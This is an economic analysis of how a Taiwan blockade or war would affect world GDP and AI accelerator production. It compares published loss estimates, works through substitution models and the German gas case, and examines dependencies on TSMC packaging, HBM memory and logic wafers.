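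Rhodium's own staff have used the figures loosely too. Charlie Vest, a co-author of the 2022 note, and Logan Wright, also of Rhodium, contributed the economic chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report that the German Marshall Fund released in January 2026. They write that Rhodium had estimated the "cost" of a limited conflict at $2–3 trillion, a range that seems to combine the blockade figure with the sanctions figure. In the next sentence they give Bloomberg's $10 trillion.

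In the chapter, Wright and Vest expect the costs of a minor conflict to rise slowly at first, because companies hold several weeks' supply of chips and markets tolerate a good deal of escalation. They expect costs to rise sharply once investors believe that a war is coming. If they are right, dividing a yearly figure by twelve would overstate the cost of the first month and might understate the cost of a later one. The chapter gives no new world total and no estimate for AI.

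An early study by the consulting firm McKinsey does estimate lost output. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, hired McKinsey in 2022 to study what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. The report was confidential until Mickle described it in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, published in the New York Times in February 2026. McKinsey estimated that US output would fall by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. These estimates are far above Bloomberg's blockade estimates of 3.2 and 8.9 percent, and also above its war estimates, even though McKinsey considered only the loss of Taiwan's chips. Perhaps McKinsey assumed that more production would stop completely, but Mickle doesn't describe the method.

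McKinsey also found that Taiwan "enabled" about $10 trillion of world GDP. That figure matches Bloomberg's estimate for a war only by coincidence, because McKinsey measured how much output depends on Taiwan, not how much would disappear. McKinsey expected many large US technology companies to have enough chips for several months, whereas Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks. McKinsey noted Taiwan's lead in assembling AI chips, but the losses that Mickle reports are for whole economies.

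Several other figures are close to $2.5 trillion and easy to confuse with Rhodium's. CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* values the goods that pass through the strait. Benzinga cites a 2022 Nikkei Asia report on what sanctions could cost. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives an estimate for a blockade.

| Trillions of dollars | What it measures | Source |
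|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | activity at risk in a blockade | Rhodium Group |
| 2.45 | goods shipped through the Taiwan Strait in 2022 | CSIS |
| 2.5 | fall in US output without Taiwan's chips | McKinsey, in Mickle |
| 2.6 | yearly exports between China and the OECD countries | Nikkei Asia, in Benzinga |
| 2.7 | loss to the world economy in a blockade | Vision of Humanity |

Only the third and fifth rows are losses. Most of the trade in the second row could continue if the strait closed, because ships can sail east of Taiwan, which Wright and Vest expect to add little to fuel costs. The fourth figure comes with the remark that it equals 3 percent of world GDP, which is correct but makes a sum of exports look like a forecast of lost output. The last figure is meant as the same kind of quantity as Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, and it is less than half as large.

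None of these figures isolates AI. The estimate closest to what an AI developer would experience may be the rise in chip prices. According to ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, a US International Trade Commission working paper found that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59 percent. A fixed budget would then buy about 63 percent as many chips. But this is an average over all logic chips, and if hardly any accelerators were for sale, even a developer with plenty of money would get far less than 63 percent as many.

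## Why AI chips barely register in GDP

If any of the published totals listed AI chips separately, the figure would be tiny. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 companies spent about $52 billion on components for AI accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, up from $22 billion in 2024. World GDP was about $110 trillion, so the components came to roughly 0.05 percent of it. By the end of 2025, 63 percent of the spending was on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Processor dies and packaging, which come mainly from TSMC, accounted for about 28 percent. At that share, they cost about $15 billion a year, a little over 0.01 percent of world GDP.

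Whether the loss of something so small can do much damage to a whole economy is an old question in economics.

### Sales weights

The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to a small change in an industry's productivity, meaning how much the industry makes from given inputs:

percentage change in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in its productivity

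The ratio in brackets is the industry's sales weight, or Domar weight. If an industry's sales equal 2 percent of GDP and its productivity falls by 10 percent, GDP falls by about 0.2 percent.

It may seem odd to use sales here, since they include the cost of inputs and GDP avoids counting inputs twice. But lower productivity wastes inputs too. A baker who burns one loaf in ten loses the flour as well as the labor, so the loss is a tenth of the bakery's sales. (Bloomberg's economists can start from value added because they count suppliers' losses separately.)

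A 10 percent fall for the makers of accelerator components would lower world GDP by about 0.005 percent, or $5 billion. Buyers pay much more for a finished accelerator than its parts cost. If they paid four times as much, accelerator sales in 2025 were about $210 billion, their weight was 0.19 percent, and the same fall would lower world GDP by about $21 billion. Sales have probably grown a lot since then, but even at $1 trillion a year their weight would be only 0.9 percent.

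The theorem works because, in an efficient market, buyers keep buying chips until the last one is worth about what it costs. Losing that chip costs the economy roughly its price. But most of the other chips were worth more to their buyers than they cost, so an estimate based on price falls further below the true loss as the shortage grows.

### Large shocks and poor substitutes

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, work out how much more damage a large shock can do than Hulten's theorem predicts. They first compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. Hardly anyone would believe this of a large shock, since shoppers can go to another store but most businesses can't work without power.

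The difference lies in how well other things can replace the missing input. If substitutes are poor, the price of the input rises by more than its quantity falls, and buyers spend a larger share of their income on it than before. Its sales weight goes up during the shortage. Baqaee and Farhi show that averaging the weights before and after gives a better estimate:

change in GDP ≈ ½ × (weight before + weight after) × change in supply

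They apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, and by 1980 production had fallen about 13 percent below its trend. Multiplying that 13 percent by oil's 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 percent, gives 0.61 percent, almost three times as much.

The same calculation works for accelerators, though it is an approximation and becomes less reliable for very large shocks. Suppose supply halves and the price rises tenfold, so buyers spend five times as much as before. The weight rises from 0.19 to 0.95 percent, with an average of 0.57. The formula multiplies this average by the logarithmic change in supply, which is 0.69 for a halving, so world GDP falls by about 0.4 percent. That is three times the uncorrected figure of 0.13 percent, but less than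 a tenth of Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade.

Halving the supply of accelerators would cost the world 1 percent of GDP through this channel only if spending on them reached about 2.7 percent of world GDP during the shortage. That is $3 trillion for half as many chips, or 28 times the old price. AI companies might pay a great deal for scarce chips, but probably not that much.

The correction is right and important, but it multiplies a very small number. Nobody can quickly produce more accelerators or more oil, but most businesses need oil to get through the year and don't need new accelerators.

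Baqaee and Farhi point out that rival firms within an industry can usually replace each other, while industries typically can't replace one another easily. Losing a single firm therefore tends to reduce GDP by less than one would predict from its sales. But TSMC makes nearly all the world's accelerators, so losing it would be more like losing an industry.

### Where AI sits in Bloomberg's model

Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in line with chip supply, with no substitution between chips and anything else. This assumption is much harsher than Hulten's theorem and doesn't rely on small weights, so critics can't fairly say that the economists ignored bottlenecks.

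The economists apply the assumption to whole groups of manufacturers, so in a blockade accelerators get the same 60 percent output cut as phones and PCs. Accelerators account for at most 0.19 percent of world GDP on the sales estimate above. If the economists cut accelerator output by 95 percent instead, the extra direct loss would be at most 0.35 × 0.19, or less than 0.07 percentage points. A blockade that nearly wiped out the supply of new AI chips would therefore cost 5.4 percent of world GDP instead of 5.3.

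The chip shortage does not directly hit cloud computing or software, so the calculation barely includes the part of the economy where frontier AI happens.

The model's 2022 trade data also predate Taiwan's recent export boom. *‘We do not believe this is a bubble’* (Chan, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports rose by nearly 35 percent in 2025, and its shipments to the United States by 78 percent, because of demand for AI. Newer data would give AI hardware more weight and raise Taiwan's estimated loss, since so much of its recent growth comes from these exports. But they wouldn't make accelerators a large part of world GDP or add cloud companies to the industries that run short of chips.

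### Why imported chips cancel out

For the United States there is another reason why AI chips hardly appear in GDP. Statisticians add up spending and then correct for trade:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a US company imports a server full of accelerators for $300,000. Investment and imports both rise by $300,000, and because GDP subtracts imports, it doesn't change. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes the server, which wasn't produced in the US. If the server never arrives, neither entry is recorded, and GDP is still the same.

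If the company also pays American builders, electricians and equipment makers $200,000 for work around the server, GDP rises by that amount. A shortage of accelerators lowers US GDP at this stage only if that work stops too. Later, the shortage also lowers GDP when the company has less computing power to sell than it planned.

The cancellation is incomplete because some of the price of a Taiwanese-made accelerator pays for design work in California. Bloomberg Economics attributes part of the US loss in a war to companies like Nvidia and Apple. The cancellation also doesn't apply to the world as a whole, since one country's imports are another's exports. The missing server reduces output in Taiwan, South Korea and other places that make its parts, and the sales weight is a reasonable guide to that loss.

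Estimates of how much AI-related investment contributed to US growth in 2025 differ widely, and imports explain much of the difference. According to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. But Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

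*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adjusts for imports quarter by quarter. It adds up the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to its figures, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports in the last quarter of 2025, and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent.

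The bank ING estimates that computers and software accounted for 44 percent of year-over-year growth in the second quarter, or 36 percent after subtracting imports of computers and chips. Imports then surged again, and the economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports subtracted.

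| Period | Before imports | After imports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | – | Furman, in Gizmodo |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 39% of growth | – | Rubinton and Patro |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points | Soto and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth | ING |
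| Third quarter of 2026 | – | about zero | Econbrowser |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the economists count different categories, all of which include some non-AI spending, and ING measures growth over a year instead of a quarter. Soto and colleagues warn that their series depends on strong assumptions. The timing of deliveries also affects the figures. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reports an estimate by Euler analysts that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, and links the surge in imports to a tariff due in December. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

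The larger percentages can mislead because they are shares of growth, which is small relative to GDP. If the economy grows by 2 percent and AI investment accounts for 40 percent of that growth, it adds 0.8 percent to GDP. The percentages also reflect the change in spending rather than its level. Suppose AI investment rises from 2 to 2.8 percent of GDP in one year and drops to zero in the next. Before accounting for imports, it adds 0.8 points to growth in the first year and subtracts 2.8 points in the second. If 60 percent of the equipment and construction comes from abroad, the second year's loss is about 1.1 points. A collapse in AI investment could therefore hurt the US economy more than that investment's recent contribution to growth suggests, mostly because domestic work would stop.

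Chinn expects the wider effects of AI imports to be small because American producers offer few substitutes. He thinks the same may be true of AI investment other than data centers and power stations. If their construction continued during a chip shortage, the shortage would barely affect US GDP in the short run.

The benefits of using AI don't yet stand out in GDP either. Soto and colleagues find that productivity trends have stayed fairly steady in industries both more and less exposed to AI, even though experiments on particular tasks often show large gains. They expect such gains to arrive years after the investment, as with earlier technologies. If they are right, a year without better models would be very hard to see in that year's GDP.

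Imported equipment that adds nothing to US GDP on balance can still be what an AI developer needs to train its next model. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the boom as a case where each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies get the gains only if they keep buying.

### The German gas debate

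In Germany in 2022, economists argued fiercely about how far to trust the assumption that nothing can replace a missing input. Events soon provided a partial answer.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany imported about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors estimated in March 2022 that a complete cutoff would cost 1 to 3 percent of GDP in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't really work.

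Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain the disagreement with a simple model. Written relative to normal levels, it is

Y = [α · g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, g is the fraction of the gas that remains, and α is gas's share of spending, about 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. If σ is zero, they can't replace it at all, and output falls in proportion to the gas supply, as Bloomberg Economics assumes for chips. If σ is one, substitution is easy, and the loss equals what gas's share of spending would suggest.

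Moll and colleagues look at a 20 percent cut in gas. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to a 60 percent cut, which is closer to the loss of cutting-edge chips in a blockade.

| Elasticity (σ) | Loss of output from a 20% cut | Loss of output from a 60% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

In the middle column, a tiny amount of substitution removes most of the damage. Moll and colleagues stress this result, which explains how serious people could differ by a factor of ten over what looks like a technical detail. The same amount of substitution helps much less in the right-hand column, because people can replace the first fifth of a missing input fairly easily but have run out of easy replacements by the time more than half of it is gone. The loss also depends on the spending share. With a share of 2 percent,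 the 2.7 percent loss becomes 4.5 percent, which Moll and colleagues consider relevant to tensions between China and Taiwan.

Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in earlier years, and industry used 26 percent less. GDP still grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't directly test the forecasts, which estimated how much lower GDP would be than if Russian gas had kept flowing. But the 12 percent forecast could only be right if the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent, which is implausible. Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast and so have an interest in defending it, but the figures make their main point hard to dispute.

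The model did well in another respect. Gas rose from about 1 percent of German spending to about 4 percent. For that rise and a 30 percent cut in imports, the averaging formula gives a loss of around 1 percent.

TSMC's most advanced chips would be harder to replace than Russian gas was, so Germany's experience doesn't justify dividing Bloomberg's numbers by ten. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its normal consumption, and extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of that. No group of suppliers could replace a similar share of TSMC's most advanced chips. German companies could also buy products such as ammonia from places with plenty of gas, whereas in a blockade every country would be short of the same chips. Substitution would also be slower, because a factory can switch a furnace from gas to oil within months, but a new fab takes years to build.

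Still, the German case makes it more likely that Bloomberg's proportional cut overstates the GDP loss, especially for cars and machinery, which might be able to use older chips from other countries. Moll and colleagues draw that general lesson and warn against underestimating market economies again.

The changes within German industry are more relevant to AI. Output of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive products fell by up to 20 percent, while the rest of industry barely declined. The damage mostly didn't spread between industries, though many people had expected it to, because customers at each step found another supplier or material. The overall economy did well partly because its most exposed industries shrank.

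Frontier AI could be in the same position as those chemical plants. If carmakers and phone makers find other chips easily, the world's GDP loss will be smaller than Bloomberg's economists expect, but AI developers will be no better off. They could be worse off if other companies outbid them for the remaining advanced capacity.

### The case for the GDP figures

The best argument for using GDP estimates as a rough guide to AI is that a chip shortage would be the main cause of both the GDP loss and the harm to AI. Bloomberg's economists attribute most of the blockade's cost to missing chips and less to tariffs. The fabs that make processors for phones and PCs also make AI accelerators, and both kinds of chip depend on the same power, materials, engineers and open ports, so a longer blockade would reduce the supply of both. Someone who knew only that a chip shortage had cost the world 5 percent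 of GDP would be right to conclude that AI developers were in serious trouble.

This is a good argument, and it is why the estimates probably rank the main scenarios correctly for AI. Dismissing them because accelerators are 0.2 percent of GDP would also be a mistake, since accelerators' share of GDP doesn't affect whether the two losses move together.

The same conflict can reduce world GDP and the supply of AI chips by different amounts. In Bloomberg's estimates, the cut in advanced electronics outside China is 60 percent in a blockade and 75 percent in a war, an increase of a quarter. The loss of world GDP rises from 5.3 to 9.6 percent, an increase of four-fifths, because much of the war's extra damage has little to do with advanced chips. If the supply of accelerators followed the rest of advanced electronics, using the GDP loss to estimate the AI loss would greatly exaggerate the difference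 between the two scenarios.

GDP losses would track the loss of AI chips even less closely if China chose which goods to stop. Bloomberg Economics considers a milder blockade in which China declares a customs regime around Taiwan and intercepts only some ships. Suppose China let phone processors and car chips through and held back only accelerators. Weighting accelerators by their sales, the world would lose around 0.2 percent of GDP, the same as Bloomberg's estimate for heightened tensions with no blockade. Even if the true loss were several times larger, the crisis would look minor in GDP terms, though AI developers outside China would have lost most of their new chips.

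## How far AI chip production would fall

A blockade that began at the end of 2026 would probably cut accelerator production by well over 90 percent, much more than the 60 percent Bloomberg Economics assumes. Nearly every accelerator has to be packaged in Taiwan, and the plants that could replace the Taiwanese ones aren't open yet. A shortage of the most advanced processor wafers would not necessarily stop production, because AI uses only about a tenth of the world's supply.

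### From wafer to server

An accelerator begins as one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC makes these dies on wafers and then cuts them apart. It does most of this in Taiwan, but its first Arizona fab has produced chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That fab supplies wafers for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators.

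The dies need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from the American company Micron. No company makes or packages HBM in the United States (James 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*).

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to the memory, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A Blackwell accelerator combines two large dies and eight memory stacks this way, according to I-Connect007. Mistakes at this step are costly because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory too. In late 2025, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan.

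Other companies, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished accelerators into servers, but they don't have to do this work in Taiwan. Foxconn and Wistron plan plants in Houston and Dallas to build Nvidia systems, and AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* reports that Quanta is considering more investment in the United States and Thailand. Taiwan also supplies power units and parts for liquid cooling, and a shortage of those could delay servers, but manufacturers elsewhere could probably learn to make cooling plates much faster than they could learn CoWoS.

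Epoch AI estimates that logic die production comes about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. In a later version of its model, the lag for logic dies is 10 weeks, counted from when the wafer is complete.

Because of these lags, a blockade would trap several weeks' worth of unfinished accelerators on the island, and a fab restarting from bare wafers would need roughly four months to ship new ones, though the trapped accelerators could ship sooner.

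Chips already in stock would partly make up for lost production in the first weeks. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of its inventory to data center GPUs. The GPU share equals about half of the $13.4 billion that Nvidia's accelerator components cost in the last quarter of 2025, or six to seven weeks of production. Some of this stock was older H200 chips that Nvidia probably meant to sell in China, and some may have been in Taiwan. If all of it was available outside Taiwan, a complete halt in production would reduce first-year deliveries by perhaps 85 to 90 percent, rather than 100 percent.

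### How much of each component AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used roughly 87 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of its HBM in 2025, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic dies. Its first estimates were over 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM and about 12 percent for logic dies, but the revisions are too small to matter here.

The researchers start from the number of accelerators each company sold, which they infer mostly from revenue. They add chips in inventory and chips that export controls left unsold, then shift everything back in time by the lags above. Next they convert accelerators into components. For logic, the calculation is

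wafers needed = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)

Suppose a wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators, 70 percent of the dies work, and 95 percent of those survive packaging. Each wafer then yields about 20 accelerators, and making a million accelerators takes about 50,000 wafers.

Finally, they divide by world supply. For logic, they take TSMC's revenue from its 3 and 5 nanometer processes (which include the "4 nanometer" process used for Blackwell), divide it by an estimated price per wafer, and scale up to include other manufacturers. This gives about 3.8 million wafers in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so they use industry reports of wafers per month. They measure HBM supply in dollars.

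Almost every step involves a guess about something companies keep secret, such as yields, prices or inventories. Epoch AI runs the model thousands of times with different values to get a range, and compares the results with outside estimates. Some are close, such as Nvidia's share of HBM, which Epoch AI puts at 69 percent and TrendForce at 68. Others differ more. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google, though JP Morgan may be counting other customers' chips too.

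The model also leaves out smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft, as well as China's Huawei and Cambricon, so AI's total use of each component is somewhat higher than these shares. The main contrast still holds, because AI's share of logic would have to be several times higher than estimated to match its share of packaging and memory.

AI's share of a component's supply shows how much room AI companies have to take supplies from other buyers, though a large share doesn't by itself show that the component is scarce. When AI companies need more logic wafers, they can outbid makers of phones and PCs, who use most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" for this reason. AI companies have few other buyers to outbid for CoWoS or HBM.

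The bottleneck in AI chip production has already shifted once, from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four designers used 98 or 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, and around 85 percent after TSMC expanded it. By the end of 2025, they were using 97 percent of HBM.

Epoch AI's component data end there, so comparable shares for 2026 don't exist. Partial figures suggest packaging capacity is still growing fast. Industry reports put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and AI's share of advanced logic to rise as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometers. On its October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan because of strong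 demand. Logic will probably constrain production more in a few years than it did in 2025.

### The scarcest component sets the total

An accelerator needs all three components in fixed amounts. A die without memory is useless, and so is a memory stack without packaging. Output therefore follows the binding constraint:

output ÷ normal output = the smallest of (supply available to AI ÷ AI's normal use), taken over logic, memory and packaging

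If the smallest ratio is above one, nothing has to fall.

Suppose a blockade removes 62 percent of advanced logic capacity, Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan's share, while all HBM remains available and plants outside Taiwan can do 2 percent of the world's suitable packaging. The 2 percent figure is only for illustration, since nobody publishes a good estimate.

| Component | AI's normal share of world supply | Share of world supply left | Accelerators it would allow |
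|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12% | 38% | 317% of normal |
| Memory | 90% | 100% | 111% of normal |
| Packaging | 90% | 2% | 2% of normal |

In a Taiwan war, the world could make 2 percent as many accelerators as usual. Assuming that accelerator output falls in proportion to lost logic chip production would give an estimate of 38 percent, about nineteen times too high.

If suitable packaging were spread around the world, with none of it in Taiwan, the same loss of logic would leave enough of every input, and accelerator output would not have to fall at all. The proportional rule would then be far too pessimistic. Bloomberg's economists weren't trying to predict accelerator output, and 60 percent may be a reasonable average for advanced electronics. But that average isn't informative about a product that uses little of the supply of one input and nearly all of another.

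The logic row depends on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that makers of phones and PCs would give up almost a third of the surviving wafers, either because AI companies paid more or because governments ordered it. The second is that the surviving fabs could make AI designs. If AI chips got only their usual 12 percent of the surviving wafers, the logic row would allow 38 percent of normal output, the same as under the proportional rule.

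### Does Taiwan make 62, 90 or 92 percent?

The figure of 38 percent is itself too generous, because published shares for Taiwan measure different things.

| Share | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometers | 2019 |
| about 90% | TSMC's share of leading-edge chips, wherever it makes them | 2026 |
| 85–95% | TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nanometers and below | 2024–25 |
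| 62% | Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic capacity | 2024 |

The oldest figure comes from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, which put Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity at 92 percent and South Korea's at 8 percent. People still quote it as if it were current, although Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fab have added advanced capacity since then.

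AmCham Taiwan puts TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent. That figure covers the whole company, including its production in Arizona. Epoch AI notes that estimates like this may include 7 nanometer capacity, and uses a range of 85 to 95 percent for the newer processes that matter for AI accelerators.

Bloomberg's 62 percent covers only Taiwan, but that explains only a little of the gap, because TSMC still makes few of its most advanced chips abroad. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in what is counted. A count of all cutting-edge capacity would include idle lines at Samsung and the fabs where Intel makes its own PC and server processors. A count of chips made for other companies would include few of Intel's.

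The narrow definition suits accelerators better. If TSMC has 90 percent of capacity at 5 nanometers and below, other companies have 10 percent. TSMC's first Arizona fab adds to that. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's output, but 20,000 wafers a month would equal about 6 percent of Epoch AI's world total for 2025. On these assumptions, a blockade would leave 16 percent of the relevant logic, or 11 to 21 percent across Epoch AI's range. AI used 10 to 12 percent in 2025, so there might be just about enough logic for normal accelerator production if AI took most of it.

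### Moving a design to another fab

Much of that surviving capacity would be unusable at first. A chip's layout follows the detailed rules of one manufacturer's process, so a company moving from TSMC to Samsung or Intel has to redo the physical layout, replace components licensed for TSMC's process, make new masks and test the result. Even within TSMC, customers have to qualify their designs on each new production line, according to GeekRadar.

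There is no standard figure for how long it takes to move a chip to Samsung or Intel. The time depends on the chip and on how much work the company has done in advance. Each round of test chips takes months to make, and volume production adds months more. Moving a large accelerator could hardly take less than a year, and two years seems more likely. Companies that already design for two manufacturers would have a big advantage.

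That leaves the Arizona fab for the first year. With 6 percent of world capacity, it could supply roughly half the dies AI used in 2025, but only if it stopped making other products. Apple alone expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. The fab also can't make Rubin's 3-nanometer dies.

TSMC's second Arizona fab is not yet producing chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that TSMC would start installing equipment there in the fourth quarter of 2026. Qualifying the lines and increasing output can then take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). This fits the schedule TSMC gave in October, which puts volume production in the third quarter of 2027. A third fab is due by the end of the decade. Construction of a fifth started on December 4, 2026,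 but it has no public production date.

### Packaging outside Taiwan

AI dies made in the United States still go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use them. *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (Nellis, Cherney and Lee, 2026) reported in April 2026 that this was true of many Arizona chips, and in July James found that it was true of every Blackwell die made there. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) described the same for the newer GB300. This has almost certainly not changed since, because neither of the Arizona plants that are supposed to take over the packaging has opened.

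One of those plants, owned by TSMC, was in the early stages of construction at the end of 2026. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang told Nellis and colleagues that the company aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029.

The other belongs to Amkor, an American packaging company that plans to start production by early 2028. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor (Morningstar, *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership*). Nvidia is helping to pay for the expansion with a prepayment (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026).

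Amkor's plant won't be big enough for all its customers. Amkor said in September 2026 that customers' commitments already exceeded the 33,000 square meters of cleanroom planned for the first phase. A second phase would add 60,000 square meters, but Amkor doesn't expect to finish it until the end of 2029. Some of the space will go to non-AI chips for Apple and other customers.

Intel is the most plausible source of help before 2028. It already does advanced packaging in the United States and, as James reports, advertises a complete American supply chain that includes this packaging. Intel can connect dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, so a package designed for CoWoS would need at least a partial redesign. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and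 that he didn't think any other company could. Wei has an interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, Intel could take over smaller accelerators more easily than the largest ones.

Companies could also avoid the problem by making accelerators that don't need CoWoS. I-Connect007 gives the example of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses ordinary graphics memory. Such chips can run many AI models, but they move data much more slowly, so they are a poor substitute when training frontier models. They would also compete for the same surviving logic wafers.

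Together, these options might supply a few percent of normal production in the first year of a blockade that began now, possibly more toward the end of that year. A fall of 90 percent or more would be hard to avoid. Companies would rush to finish the Arizona plants, but they would still have to install and qualify equipment and train people to run it.

The lost production would be hard to make up later. Arizona could store its finished wafers and memory makers could store HBM until packaging resumed, but packaging would still limit output. If the four designers normally use 87 percent of CoWoS capacity, only 13 percent is spare, so clearing one year's backlog at constant capacity would take almost seven years. TSMC is expanding quickly enough to shorten that a lot, though AI companies would also want the new capacity for new chips.

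By the end of the decade, TSMC's Arizona plants could make the fall in AI chip production from a blockade much smaller than it would be today, even if most chips still come from Taiwan. The economist Lien Hsien-ming, cited by AmCham Taiwan, expects TSMC to have moved less than 15 percent of its advanced manufacturing to the United States by January 2029. Suppose it reaches 15 percent, AI by then needs 30 percent of advanced logic, American plants can package everything Arizona makes, and other manufacturers contribute nothing. If AI got all of Arizona's wafers during a blockade, there would be enough for half of normal accelerator production.

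TSMC is meanwhile expanding even more in Taiwan. Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports that three of the new packaging plants will join two already in mass production at one site in southern Taiwan. Once TSMC has finished all the Arizona fabs it had announced, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below will be there, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, so most of that capacity will still be exposed.

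### Korean memory in a blockade and in a war

South Korea could keep making HBM during a blockade of Taiwan. In the first year there might even be a surplus, because the blockade would cut off the Taiwanese packaging lines that normally use it.

Korean memory isn't completely independent of Taiwan, though. In 2024, SK Hynix and TSMC announced that TSMC would help make the base die, the bottom layer of the stack, for the next generation of memory, HBM4. If those dies come from Taiwan, SK Hynix would have to find another source in a war or make more of its older memory. Micron also makes some of its memory in Taiwan.

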